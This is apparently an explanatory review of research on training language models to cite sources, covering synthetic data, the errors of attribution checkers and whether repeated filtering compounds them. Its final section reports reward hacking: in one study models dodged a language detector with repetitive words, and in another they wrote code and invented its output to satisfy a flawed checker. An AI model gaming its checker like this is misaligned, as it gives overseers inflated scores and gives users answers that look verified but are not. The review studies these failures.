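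The real sources are messier. ChatReport passages can start and stop mid-sentence, and ClimateQA passages contain citations, which a model can confuse with the ones it is supposed to write.

After fine-tuning on SynSciQA, both open models improved on all four test sets. When trained on the most heavily filtered data, they performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on ChatReport and ClimateQA. Scores on the synthetic test were much higher than on the real ones, but the correlations between them were 0.91 to 0.98 for attributability. A developer could therefore use synthetic questions to decide when to stop training, but not to predict how well the model will cite real documents.

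### Does quality matter more than quantity?

To separate the effects of quality and quantity, Schimanski and colleagues drew random samples of 669 examples from the unfiltered set and from the set that passed the first filter. Comparing sets of 669 shows the effect of quality, and comparing a sample with its full source set shows the effect of quantity. They trained both models for five passes over each set and scored them after every pass.

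Training Zephyr on 669 unfiltered examples gave an average attributability of 56 on the synthetic test over the five passes. Training it on 669 examples that had passed both filters gave an average of 81. The untrained model scored 13, so even the unfiltered data produced a large improvement.

The next table combines the results for both models and all the test sets. Each p-value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large for the second training set if the two sets were equally good. Source quality is the share of answers that pass the first filter's test. It can be measured only on SynSciQA and GenSearch.

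| Training sets compared | What changes | p, attributability | p, source quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered: 669 and 2,143 | Quantity | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| First filter: 669 and 1,386 | Quantity | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Unfiltered and first filter, 669 each | Quality | 0.003 | < 0.001 |
| First filter and both filters, 669 each | Quality | < 0.001 | 0.13 |
| Unfiltered and both filters, 669 each | Quality | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

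Improving data quality helped, but adding more data made no detectable difference. The test overstates the certainty because it counts five successive versions of one model as independent results. A gap as large as Zephyr's is still unlikely to be due to chance.

The largest set is only about three times the size of the smallest, so the evidence about quantity covers a narrow range. It supports discarding two thirds of a small, noisy dataset, but it doesn't show that more data of the same quality wouldn't help. SynQA's models kept improving as their training set grew from 130,000 examples to about a million.

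Filtering also mattered far more here than in WebGLM, where it barely changed the trained model, possibly because SynSciQA's errors are more consistent. If GPT-3.5 often leaves the citation off a certain kind of sentence, a student model can learn to do the same, whereas random wrong citation numbers may cancel out.

The same two entailment models filter the data and compute attributability, so part of the second filter's benefit could come from learning to write answers that those models classify as supported. The second filter had no significant effect on source quality, which doesn't depend on the entailment models. To test the attributability score, Schimanski and colleagues had people judge 320 answers from eight versions of the models. Across the 32 combinations of model and test set, human judgements and attributability correlated at 0.82. This is good evidence that the score ranks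 models sensibly, but the score could still exaggerate the gains despite the high correlation.

Better formatting also explains some of the improvement, because a sentence with a malformed citation counts as unsupported. But fine-tuning still raised the scores when Schimanski and colleagues excluded such sentences.

The filters also favour short answers, because one bad sentence disqualifies the whole answer. If each sentence has a 90% chance of passing, a two-sentence answer passes 81% of the time and a four-sentence answer 66%. Filtering shortened the average training answer from 4.3 sentences to 3.9, and the trained models also wrote shorter answers. On ClimateQA, Llama's answers averaged 5.3 sentences after training on unfiltered data and 4.2 after training on filtered data. Schimanski and colleagues consider helpfulness too hard to define and don't score it, so it is unknown how much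 useful content the shorter answers leave out.

### SynQA: choosing the evidence first

In SynSciQA, a model still has to find the evidence while it writes the answer. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) instead choose the evidence first, then have a model write a question and answer to fit it.

SynQA also has a narrower goal. A model trained on it receives a question, a finished answer and a text with numbered sentences, and outputs the numbers of the sentences that support the answer. The model doesn't write the answer, so it can't learn to avoid unsupported claims. It resembles IBM's Granite add-on, which inserts citations into text that another model wrote.

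For questions that combine several facts, the procedure is as follows:

1. A program picks a sentence from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article that links to another article. It follows the link, picks a sentence there, and may follow one more link.
2. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters sees only the chosen sentences and the titles of their articles. It writes a short question and answer based on them.
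3. The program puts the sentences back into their articles and adds up to three similar articles for each as distractors.

In the paper's example, the program starts at Michael Jordan's article and follows links to the Chicago Bulls and their arena:

| Article | Chosen sentence, in brief |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 3: He won six championships with the Bulls |
| Chicago Bulls | 47: The United Center hosts the team's home games |
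| United Center | 93: It is an arena on Chicago's Near West Side |

The question is which arena Jordan won his championships in with the Bulls, and the answer is the United Center. The training example consists of the question, the answer, the articles and the labels 3, 47 and 93.

The answer is wrong for half of the titles, because the Bulls moved to the United Center in 1994, after Jordan had won three of the six. The sentences only establish where the team plays now, but the question is about the past. The labels are also incomplete. Sentence 94 describes the arena as the home of the Bulls, so it supports the answer as well as sentence 47 does, but training on these labels would teach the model to leave it out.

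The example may be an illustration rather than real output, but the procedure would not prevent either problem. The prompt forbids outside information, but no filter checks the output for it. Radevski and colleagues don't report an error analysis of the data, so it is unclear how often the chosen sentences fail to support the answer.

SynQA also contains conversations, in which later questions refer back to earlier ones with words like "she" or "there". For these, Llama receives a whole article, writes five to ten questions with answers, and lists the supporting sentences itself. The labels in this part of the data therefore depend on which sentences the model selects, rather than on evidence fixed in advance.

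### A small model against larger ones

Radevski and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on about a million of these examples. They scored the model by comparing the sentences it chose with sentences that people had labelled, without using an attribution checker. Their F1 score combines precision, the share of chosen sentences that are correct, and recall, the share of correct sentences that the model chose.

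Questions in SQuAD usually require one sentence from a Wikipedia article to answer, and those in HotpotQA require several from different articles. QuAC and CoQA contain conversations, which Llama 70B rewrote as separate questions for this comparison.

| Model and training | SQuAD | HotpotQA | QuAC, rewritten | CoQA, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, prompted | 46.7 | 8.9 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
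| Llama 70B, prompted | 95.5 | 52.5 | 88.7 | 79.8 |
| Llama 1B, labels from three models | 93.0 | 54.3 | 75.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 1B, human labels | 98.3 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 1B, SynQA | 96.1 | 78.2 | 91.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 1B, SynQA and human labels | 98.2 | 85.8 | 93.6 | 77.6 |

The third row uses the conventional order. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters looked for the evidence behind existing SQuAD and HotpotQA answers, and their majority vote set the labels. SynQA did better on every dataset, but a much larger model wrote its examples, so the order isn't the only difference.

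The HotpotQA results are better evidence for choosing the sentences first. Llama 70B scored 52.5 when it had to find the evidence itself, but the small model trained on questions Llama 70B wrote scored 78.2. A small model trained to imitate Llama 70B's own choices of evidence would probably have done much worse.

However, the prompt may have hurt Llama 70B's performance. It asked for only the sentences with the explicit information needed to answer directly, which could lead a model to omit the linking facts that HotpotQA's labels require. Llama 70B's precision was 87.6, but its recall was 37.5. SynQA's examples, by contrast, come from a procedure modelled on HotpotQA.

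Training on human labels still works better on SQuAD and HotpotQA, where those labels come from the same datasets as the test questions. Radevski and colleagues write that SynQA consistently does better on other datasets, but in this table it leads the better of two versions trained on human labels by only 0.9 points on QuAC and ties it on CoQA. Among the 1B models, the one trained on both kinds of data scores highest on each.

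The lead is much larger on the original conversations. OR-QuAC is a variant of QuAC, and DoQA covers cooking, travel and films.

| Model and training | QuAC | CoQA | OR-QuAC | DoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted | 86.7 | 75.5 | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 88.1 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 83.5 |
| Llama 1B, human labels | 69.0 | 70.8 | 59.5 | 62.2 |
| Llama 1B, SynQA | 91.3 | 76.2 | 94.0 | 90.2 |

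The 1B model beats one 70 times its size on three of the four datasets. The exception is CoQA, whose texts are more varied and include children's stories, literature, school exams and news. The comparison with human labels is uneven because the human-labelled examples contain only standalone questions, while SynQA includes conversations. Training on human-labelled conversations would show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

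### Do the highlights help people?

Twelve people judged whether answers were correct according to a text. Each person did this with no highlights, with sentences highlighted by the untrained 1B model, and with sentences highlighted by the model trained on SynQA. The order of the conditions varied.

| Highlights | Average time per answer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171.8 seconds | 84.1% |
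| Llama 1B, prompted | 163.4 seconds | 77.3% |
| Llama 1B, SynQA | 148.6 seconds | 86.4% |

SynQA's highlights saved 23 seconds per answer, or about 14%. The gain in accuracy is small enough that it could be chance. If each person judged eleven answers per condition, which would fit the percentages, the gain is three judgements out of 132. Poor highlights may reduce accuracy, since people were less accurate with the untrained model's highlights than with none, but this could also be chance in such a small study.

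Every answer in SynQA's training data is supposed to have supporting sentences, so the data doesn't train the model to report when there are none. SynSciQA covers this case by including prompts without a relevant source.

### Easier questions than people ask

When a model writes a question from a few sentences, the answer is already in front of it, and the question tends to be about exactly what the sentences state. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared human questions with questions that GPT-4o wrote from documents in four collections. One human question in ASQA was how many state parks there are in Virginia, which depends on the year. GPT-4o wrote a question for the same collection about which award a named actor won at a particular film festival in 2009. Question-answering systems consistently did better on the synthetic questions,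 which they could often answer from the top search result alone.

Careful instructions don't remove the problem. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4-Turbo imitate DROP, a collection of questions that require reasoning about quantities in a text. They needed several filters, including one to remove questions that depend on outside knowledge, such as the rules of a sport. In the end, one of the researchers judged 88.7% of a sample valid. The valid questions were still easier than the human ones. GPT-4-Turbo scored 81.8 on its own questions and 59.3 on DROP's. The other four models tested also scored higher on the synthetic version, so GPT-4-Turbo's familiarity with its own style can't fully explain the difference.

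Both studies are about test questions, and easy questions can still make useful training data. SynQA's model did well on questions that people wrote, but many of these are also close to their source, since crowdworkers wrote the questions in SQuAD and HotpotQA about particular Wikipedia texts. A vague question from someone who hasn't seen the document, like the one about Virginia's parks, is a harder test.

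## What attribution checkers get wrong

Nearly every system described so far uses an attribution checker to select its training data, score its answers, or both. The reliability of the results therefore depends on how often checkers are wrong and whether they tend to accept bad citations or reject good ones.

### Agreement with people

For the *LongCite* paper, Zhang and colleagues had people judge 1,064 statements and 909 citations, then compared the verdicts with those of GPT-4o and of ALCE's scoring method, which uses TRUE. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck. Two judges who each accept 90% of citations at random will still agree on 82% of them. With $p_o$ for the share of cases on which two judges agree and $p_e$ for the share expected by chance,

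$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The chance figures below follow from the other two columns.

| Score and checker | Agreement with people | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall, TRUE | 64.7% | 53% | 0.247 |
| Citation recall, GPT-4o | 80.2% | 51% | 0.593 |
| Citation precision, TRUE | 47.4% | 38% | 0.146 |
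| Citation precision, GPT-4o | 88.8% | 68% | 0.655 |

When TRUE and people disagree on citation precision, TRUE has nearly always rejected a citation that people accepted. People accepted roughly 80% of the citations. At that rate, the figures in the table imply that TRUE accepted only about 31%, and that people rejected about one in twenty of those.

Some of this gap comes from ALCE's rules, which are stricter than the raters' about partial support and uncited introductory sentences, so even a perfect entailment model would disagree with the raters.

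Long documents are also an unfavourable test for TRUE because the cited text is often a sentence or two taken out of context, and some of the documents are in Chinese, while TRUE was trained on English datasets. On ALCE's English passages, TRUE got about one in seven recall judgements wrong.

TRUE did much worse in a second check on ALCE data. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) labelled 215 examples by hand, and TRUE classified only 54% of them correctly as supported or unsupported. The two samples may differ in difficulty, but the gap suggests that TRUE's error rate won't always be close to one in seven.

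### Too strict or too lenient?

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines human verdicts from seven datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. The table shows each checker's errors as a percentage of all claims. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before giving its verdict.

| Dataset | TRUE, wrongly accepted | TRUE, wrongly rejected | GPT-4, wrongly accepted | GPT-4, wrongly rejected |
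|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA (specialists' questions) | 17.8 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 13.9 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (AI search engines) | 16.2 | 15.3 | 19.5 | 8.5 |
| AttributedQA (short factual questions) | 7.8 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| LFQA (questions from ELI5) | 1.2 | 17.9 | 14.9 | 4.8 |
| BEGIN (conversations) | 4.8 | 8.7 | 18.3 | 3.7 |
| AttrEval-GenSearch (AI search engine) | 2.5 | 20.4 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
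| HAGRID (questions about entities) | 14.4 | 6.8 | 18.5 | 5.2 |
| **Average** | **9.2** | **14.8** | **16.5** | **7.5** |

GPT-4 and TRUE were each wrong about 24% of the time, but GPT-4's errors were mostly accepting unsupported claims, while TRUE's were mostly rejecting supported ones. Half the claims were unsupported, and GPT-4 accepted about 33% of these, compared with about 18% for TRUE. TRUE was therefore the safer filter for training data here, although the share of unsupported claims it accepted ranged from 2% on LFQA to 36% on ExpertQA.

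GPT-4 accepted the fewest unsupported claims on AttrEval-GenSearch, where the answers came from a version of Bing that ran on GPT-4. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the dataset, reported an accuracy of about 85% for GPT-4 and warned that the result might be biased because GPT-4 was judging its own output.

Stricter instructions don't solve the problem. When Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check every detail, accuracy rose only slightly, and the change mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. Fine-tuning on 13,000 human-labelled examples helped more, raising the average score of the models they trained by 9.0 points on the four datasets that supplied the examples and by 4.6 on the other three.

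### Small checkers

A small checker can do better than TRUE. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of human verdicts from ten datasets, including summaries, conversations and answers with sources. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50%.

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost of checking about 13,000 claims |
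|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE | 11 billion | 61.0 | $7.39 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | Not public | 75.3 | $107 |

AlignScore, which filters CaLF's training data, beat TRUE with about a thirtieth of the parameters. TRUE's accuracy ranged from 52.3 on a set of news summaries to 87.2 on one set of answers, so its low average partly reflects tasks unlike citation checking.

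Much of MiniCheck's accuracy comes from synthetic training data. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined, then a document containing both. Removing one of the sentences produced a similar document that no longer supports the claim. A checker trained on such pairs can't succeed by looking for a single matching sentence. The training set contained only 14,000 synthetic examples, along with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

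### Common mistakes

Li and colleagues read 321 of GPT-3.5's errors and attributed 66% to missed details or faulty inferences. In one of these, the source describes a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime", and GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that he became a traitor. Another 27% arose because the human annotators saw the whole web page and the model saw only an extract. Measured error rates therefore include some cases where the checker gave a reasonable verdict on the text it had.

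Attribution checkers find partial support especially difficult to recognise. In an example from Hu and colleagues, an answer says that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the cited passage only lists Ledger among the film's stars. They produced many such cases automatically by taking linked facts from a database, deleting one, and having ChatGPT turn the rest into a passage. Among models not trained for this task, GPT-4 had the highest F1 at recognising partial support, but scored only 0.46, or 0.52 with examples in its prompt. The models often mistook partial support for full support.

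A finer test checked the individual facts in 200 partially supported answers. People found support for 58% of the facts, GPT-4 for 84% and TRUE for 44%, so GPT-4 was too lenient and TRUE too strict, as in *AttributionBench*. A fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of only 0.24 for partial support on the hand-labelled ALCE examples, although it scored 0.92 on test cases made the same way as its training data.

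Checkers can also struggle when an answer combines several passages, such as one that names a film's director and another that gives the director's birthplace. In the study by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4's overall score fell from 0.69 when one passage was enough to 0.45 when passages had to be combined this way. Several open models scored about the same on both, including Llama-3.1-70B at 0.55 on each, although the study describes the problem as a general weakness.

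A checker may have to combine sentences even within one passage. In an example from *MiniCheck*, one speaker in a broadcast relays the airlines' argument that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, and another replies that weather is understandable but labour is not. A summary that says "experts disagree" with the airlines is therefore right about labour but wrong about weather.

GPT-4o also marked down some citations in the LongCite test because the source text contained unclear phrases such as "he" or "our method". Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing these phrases with what they refer to, but didn't test this. The *MiniCheck* team tested a similar change to claims rather than sources, having GPT-4 rewrite them so that they made sense alone. This changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but GPT-4's accuracy as a checker stayed at 75.3 and MiniCheck-FT5's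 fell by 0.6. Clarifying the source might still help, because an isolated source sentence may lack information that the checker can't guess.

A single number or qualifier can determine whether a source supports a claim. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) describe a claim that a Taylor series, a tool for approximating functions, is a finite sum, although the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. When they planted 19 kinds of error in a report, eight language models rejected about 86% of the subtlest changes, such as understated numbers, and nearly all of the reversed statements.

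People who study checkers can also miss inferences that require arithmetic. In an example from *AttributionBench*, the claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The source says that by 2026 Ireland will have been absent from the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". The human label marked the claim as supported, but GPT-3.5 rejected it. Li and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the human label because they thought the extract couldn't establish the date. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the human label was right.

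Attribution checkers can mistake a passage that shares a subject with a claim for one that supports it. Hu and colleagues describe answers that name a video game's soundtrack and cite a passage about the game's designer. Models often accepted such citations, apparently because both texts mention the game. GPT-4's F1 for recognising irrelevant passages was 0.47 without examples in the prompt, although mistaking one kind of unsupported claim for another also lowers this score.

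### Copied passages and extra citations

A high citation score can be misleading even when the checker makes no mistake. Aly and colleagues tested this on ASQA by replacing CaLF's answers with text copied from the retrieved passages. In a second test, they kept CaLF's answers but made every sentence cite every passage.

| Answer | Citation recall | Citation precision | Fluency (MAUVE) | Expected short answers | Length in tokens |
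|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaLF | 84.1 | 83.8 | 80.1 | 39.9% | 71 |
| All passages copied | 98.2 | 98.7 | 11.8 | 50.6% | 628 |
| First 100 tokens copied | 96.1 | 96.3 | 16.2 | 22.8% | 100 |
| CaLF, every sentence citing all passages | 75.6 | 36.4 | 80.1 | 39.9% | 71 |

TRUE correctly accepts the copied sentences, because every text entails itself. The flaw is in the metric, which doesn't measure whether the text answers the question, so a better entailment model would move the copied answers' scores even closer to 100. Their fluency scores fall sharply because human answers look nothing like a series of encyclopedia extracts.

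The last row does show a checker error. Adding passages can't remove support that a sentence already has, so recall should have stayed the same or risen, but it fell by 8.5 points. For at least that share of sentences, TRUE accepted the original citations but rejected a longer text that included them, so one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Aly and colleagues found that TRUE gives more weight to information near the beginning of its input and does much worse when the support is in the last passage. The order of the passages can therefore affect the score.

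### Language models as citation checkers in 2026

Most of these results come from older checkers. Leung and colleagues, at PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested eight newer language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a long report covering 25 subjects. They planted errors in about 60% of its claims and extracted 624 claim-source pairs. Each model judged whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, making 1,248 decisions in all.

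Kappa for factual support ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6. The F1 scores were too close for the test to establish which model was best, although the most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the rejection of good citations. The models wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of supported claims, while they caught most of the planted errors. But the conclusion doesn't hold equally for all eight. The published rates imply the following approximate counts for the models at the two ends of that range:

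| Checker | Supported claims wrongly rejected, of 115 | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted, of 509 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 | 71 |

About 43% of the citations that GPT-5.4-mini accepted were bad, compared with 16% for GPT-OSS-120B. These shares are high because the report had unusually many errors. If 80% of citations were good and the error rates stayed the same, only about 4% of those accepted by GPT-5.4-mini would be bad. The two models have almost the same kappa (0.58 and 0.59), so checkers with similar agreement scores can differ greatly in how many bad citations they accept.

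Leung and colleagues' labeling method could also hide mistakes that the models share. Six language models, including two of the eight under test, first judged every pair, and a human reviewer then examined their decisions. The reviewer confirmed all 870 unanimous decisions and checked the other 378 more closely. If all six models made the same mistake, the reviewer would have had to overrule a unanimous decision to correct it. The benchmark also consists of one report, so the exact rates may not apply to other documents.

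### A source can support an answer without being used

All these checkers compare a finished sentence with a passage, so they can't detect whether the model got the information from that passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced what the model wrote. A model may write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a passage that happens to agree. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the passage.

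For someone checking one fact, a correct citation may be enough. Whether the model actually used the source it cites matters more when sources conflict, because a model that answers from memory can cite whichever source agrees with its answer and ignore the rest. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where readers may struggle to judge complicated sources for themselves.

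Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from sources, on questions from Natural Questions. After the model answered with citations, they added a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and ran the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

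A phrase on its own doesn't support a claim, so these citations suggest that the model was matching words. They are weaker evidence that it answered from memory, since it could have read the fact in the original passage and then cited the altered one as well. The documents in the last two groups were also on the right subject, so the model might have cited some of them without the added phrase. Rerunning the questions with unaltered documents would show how many.

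Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, along with either a sentence containing the answer or an unrelated one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to begin a citation or to end the sentence.

The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. When the document mentioned Uganda, early layers changed how the model represented "Uganda" in the question. Copying that representation between runs that asked the same question could switch the citation on or off. The representation of the answer, Kampala, was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that triggers a citation may be partly separate from the one that finds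 the answer.

Strengthening the identified parts of the model restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On HotpotQA, where the model has to cite every document it needs and no others, strengthening the same parts raised the success rate only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

The study covers one model and mostly single-document questions, and it didn't trace how the model produced its answers. Its design may also exaggerate the role of names. The unrelated sentences were about other people or places, so matching the name was enough to tell which documents were useful. A sentence about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would better test whether the model uses more than the name.

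## Whether repeated training multiplies a checker's errors

A method that filters its data only once exposes the model to the checker's mistakes in a single round of training. CaLF and START alternate between filtering and training, so a mistake in one round's training data can affect the sentences the checker evaluates in the next. Whether errors grow this way depends more on whether the checker keeps making the same mistakes than on how many it makes.

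### The arithmetic of repeated selection

Suppose the cited passages support 50% of a model's sentences. Another 45% contain ordinary errors, such as wrong dates, and the checker catches most of them. The last 5% are unsupported sentences in the checker's blind spot, so it accepts them all. Such a sentence might resemble CaLF's answer about soap operas, which joined phrases from its source into an explanation that the source doesn't give.

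The checker passes 90% of the supported sentences, 20% of the ordinary errors and 100% of the errors in its blind spot. Out of 100 sentences, 45 supported sentences, 9 ordinary errors and 5 blind-spot errors pass, for a total of 59. If the next model writes the three kinds in the same proportions, 45/59 or 76% of its sentences are supported, and 5/59 or 8% are blind-spot errors. The table repeats the calculation in rounded percentages.

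| Rounds completed | Supported | Ordinary errors | Blind spot | Pass rate | Unsupported sentences that pass | Supported, if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 28 | 50 |
| 1 | 76 | 15 | 8 | 80 | 49 | 76 |
| 2 | 86 | 4 | 11 | 88 | 79 | 91 |
| 3 | 87 | 1 | 12 | 91 | 95 | 97 |
| 4 | 87 | 0 | 13 | 91 | 99 | 99 |
| 8 | 81 | 0 | 19 | 92 | 100 | 100 |

Filtering helps a lot at first because it removes the errors the checker can catch. Once those are gone, the errors it misses keep becoming more common, and the share of citations that actually support their claims starts to fall, even though the pass rate still rises slowly.

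The last column shows a checker with the same error rate but no blind spot. The first checker initially passes 14 of the 50 unsupported sentences, or 28%. If a checker passed a random 28% of unsupported sentences in every round, the unsupported share would fall from 50% to 24%, 9%, 3% and 1%. The two checkers give identical results before training and after the first round. Their pass rates also stay close, with the second checker's rising from 59% to 75%, 85% and 88%.

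In general, if a kind of sentence starts with share $x_i$ and passes with probability $a_i$, its share after $k$ rounds is

$$\frac{x_i\,a_i^k}{\sum_j x_j\,a_j^k}.$$

The checker wrongly rejects 10% of the supported sentences, so the ratio of blind-spot sentences to supported ones grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per round. If it rejected none, the ratio would stay at 1 to 10 and the blind spot would level off at 9%. If it rejected 30%, roughly TRUE's average in *AttributionBench*, the blind spot would reach 22% after three rounds instead of 12%.

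With enough rounds, only the kind of sentence with the highest pass rate remains. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves more generally that a model retrained repeatedly on selected samples of its own output converges to the highest-scoring outputs it could produce at the start. In the example, those outputs are the sentences in the checker's blind spot, although they would take 22 rounds to outnumber the supported sentences.

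The calculation assumes that the model copies the proportions exactly, that the checker never changes, and that no new data enters. START filters whole answers, but if errors fall independently across sentences, this leaves the shares the same and only lowers the pass rate, to about 12% at the start for four-sentence answers. The assumption about copying matters more. A model might learn from the accepted answers to stay close to its passages, which would reduce both kinds of error. Preference pairs could have the opposite effect, since they push a model further than imitation does towards what the checker accepts.

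### Swapping CaLF's checker

Aly and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on citations. They trained CaLF with four different checkers filtering its training data and scored every result with TRUE. For simplicity, they limited each round to 32 filtered examples and left out the weighted loss. The middle column shows how well each checker separates accurate summaries from inaccurate ones, according to human judgements collected for the *TRUE* benchmark.

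| Checker that filters the data | Accuracy on summaries | Citation F1 on ASQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model based on DeBERTa | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| TRUE | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| AlignScore | 84.8 | 74.0 |
| Newer model based on T5 | 87.8 | 77.7 |

Better checkers give better citations, except for TRUE, which ranks third on the summaries but produces the highest citation score by more than four points. A line through the other three results would put TRUE's citation score at about 74, so filtering and scoring with the same model seems to add about eight points. Aly and colleagues attribute the excess to the model's biases carrying over into the evaluation.

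The estimate of eight points is rough because it rests on three other checkers, and skill at judging summaries may not carry over to citations. TRUE could be a better filter for this task than the benchmark suggests. The newer T5 model also resembles TRUE, so its score of 77.7 may also be somewhat inflated. Human ratings of all four trained models would show how much of the excess is real.

Even if all eight points are inflation, the experiment doesn't show that errors compound. It gives one final score per checker, and a single round of filtering with TRUE might have produced the same inflation. If errors compounded, the gap between TRUE's scores and human judgements would widen from round to round.

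The excess might not come from bad citations. A model can raise its score by writing unsupported sentences that TRUE accepts, or by avoiding supported sentences that TRUE wrongly rejects, for instance by staying closer to the wording of a passage. The second method inflates the model's score relative to other systems but doesn't mislead readers about the source.

### START's three rounds

The checker's errors should compound in START, because it trains for three rounds and uses TRUE for both selection and scoring. Its pass rate rose to 95.9%, much as in the table above, but it would rise similarly if the checker's errors were purely random.

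Correctness fell on ELI5 and StrategyQA between the first and third rounds, which is some reason for concern, though it rose on ASQA. Tests of START with parts removed suggest that stronger selection makes answers lose more content. Without preference pairs, ELI5 correctness fell by 1.0 points instead of 1.7, and StrategyQA correctness rose from 63.7 to 67.8. Without the warm-up, ELI5 correctness nearly halved, from 12.1 to 6.4, while citation F1 rose from 14.4 to 42.2.

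The checker's errors didn't necessarily cause these losses, though. A model that learns to leave out claims its passages don't support would score lower on ELI5 correctness even if TRUE classified every sentence correctly.

The human ratings are a better test for a blind spot in TRUE. If repeated training had filled the answers with sentences that TRUE wrongly accepts, people should have rejected many of them, but they found START's statements the best supported of the five systems they rated. A blind spot could still exist among the statements with only partial support, but this is unlikely because TRUE tends to be too strict about partial support.

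Huang and colleagues had people rate only a small sample of the final model's outputs, so a small blind spot could have grown without anyone noticing. But the results make a large blind spot unlikely after three rounds.

### What happens under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning experiments can track a checker's errors much more closely because their tasks have known answers. The model writes several answers to each question, and a checker scores each one 1 or 0. Training then makes answers that score above the average for their question more likely, and the others less likely.

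Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums with long decimals and added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Both models began with about 20% of answers correct and reached 90% when the checker made no mistakes. Random errors slowed training but barely changed their final accuracy.

Consistently rejecting correct answers had a similar effect, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, since only correct answers could pass.

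Consistent wrong acceptances did lasting damage. A checker that accepted any sum close enough to the right one was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and progress stalled. The table above shows the same pattern, with the share of unsupported sentences that pass climbing from 28% to nearly 100% although the checker never changes.

In another test, the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, and its accuracy levelled off below the normal result. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and invent the code's output, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

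To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers with a given feature tend to be better or worse than other answers to the same question. If $S_t$ is the set of answers with feature $t$, and $A^*(y)$ compares an answer's true score with its group's average, then

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

Rewarding a common feature usually led to collapse if the feature had a negative value, and to a plateau if it had a positive one. For citations, this means that a checker's bias towards sentences copied from the passage is fairly safe, because the passage usually supports them. A checker that accepts any sentence on the same subject as its passage is more dangerous.

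The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. A checker that accepted near misses only above the correct sum, or only below it, accepted fewer wrong answers than one that allowed them on both sides. But the models trained with the one-sided checker ended up worse, probably because its errors taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied a task that is closer to citation than arithmetic is. A model explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action and cited the facts that decided the case. A program could work out exactly which facts mattered. Trained with this program as the checker, a 4-billion-parameter model improved its score from 0.731 to between 0.838 and 0.905 on rules that it hadn't seen in training.

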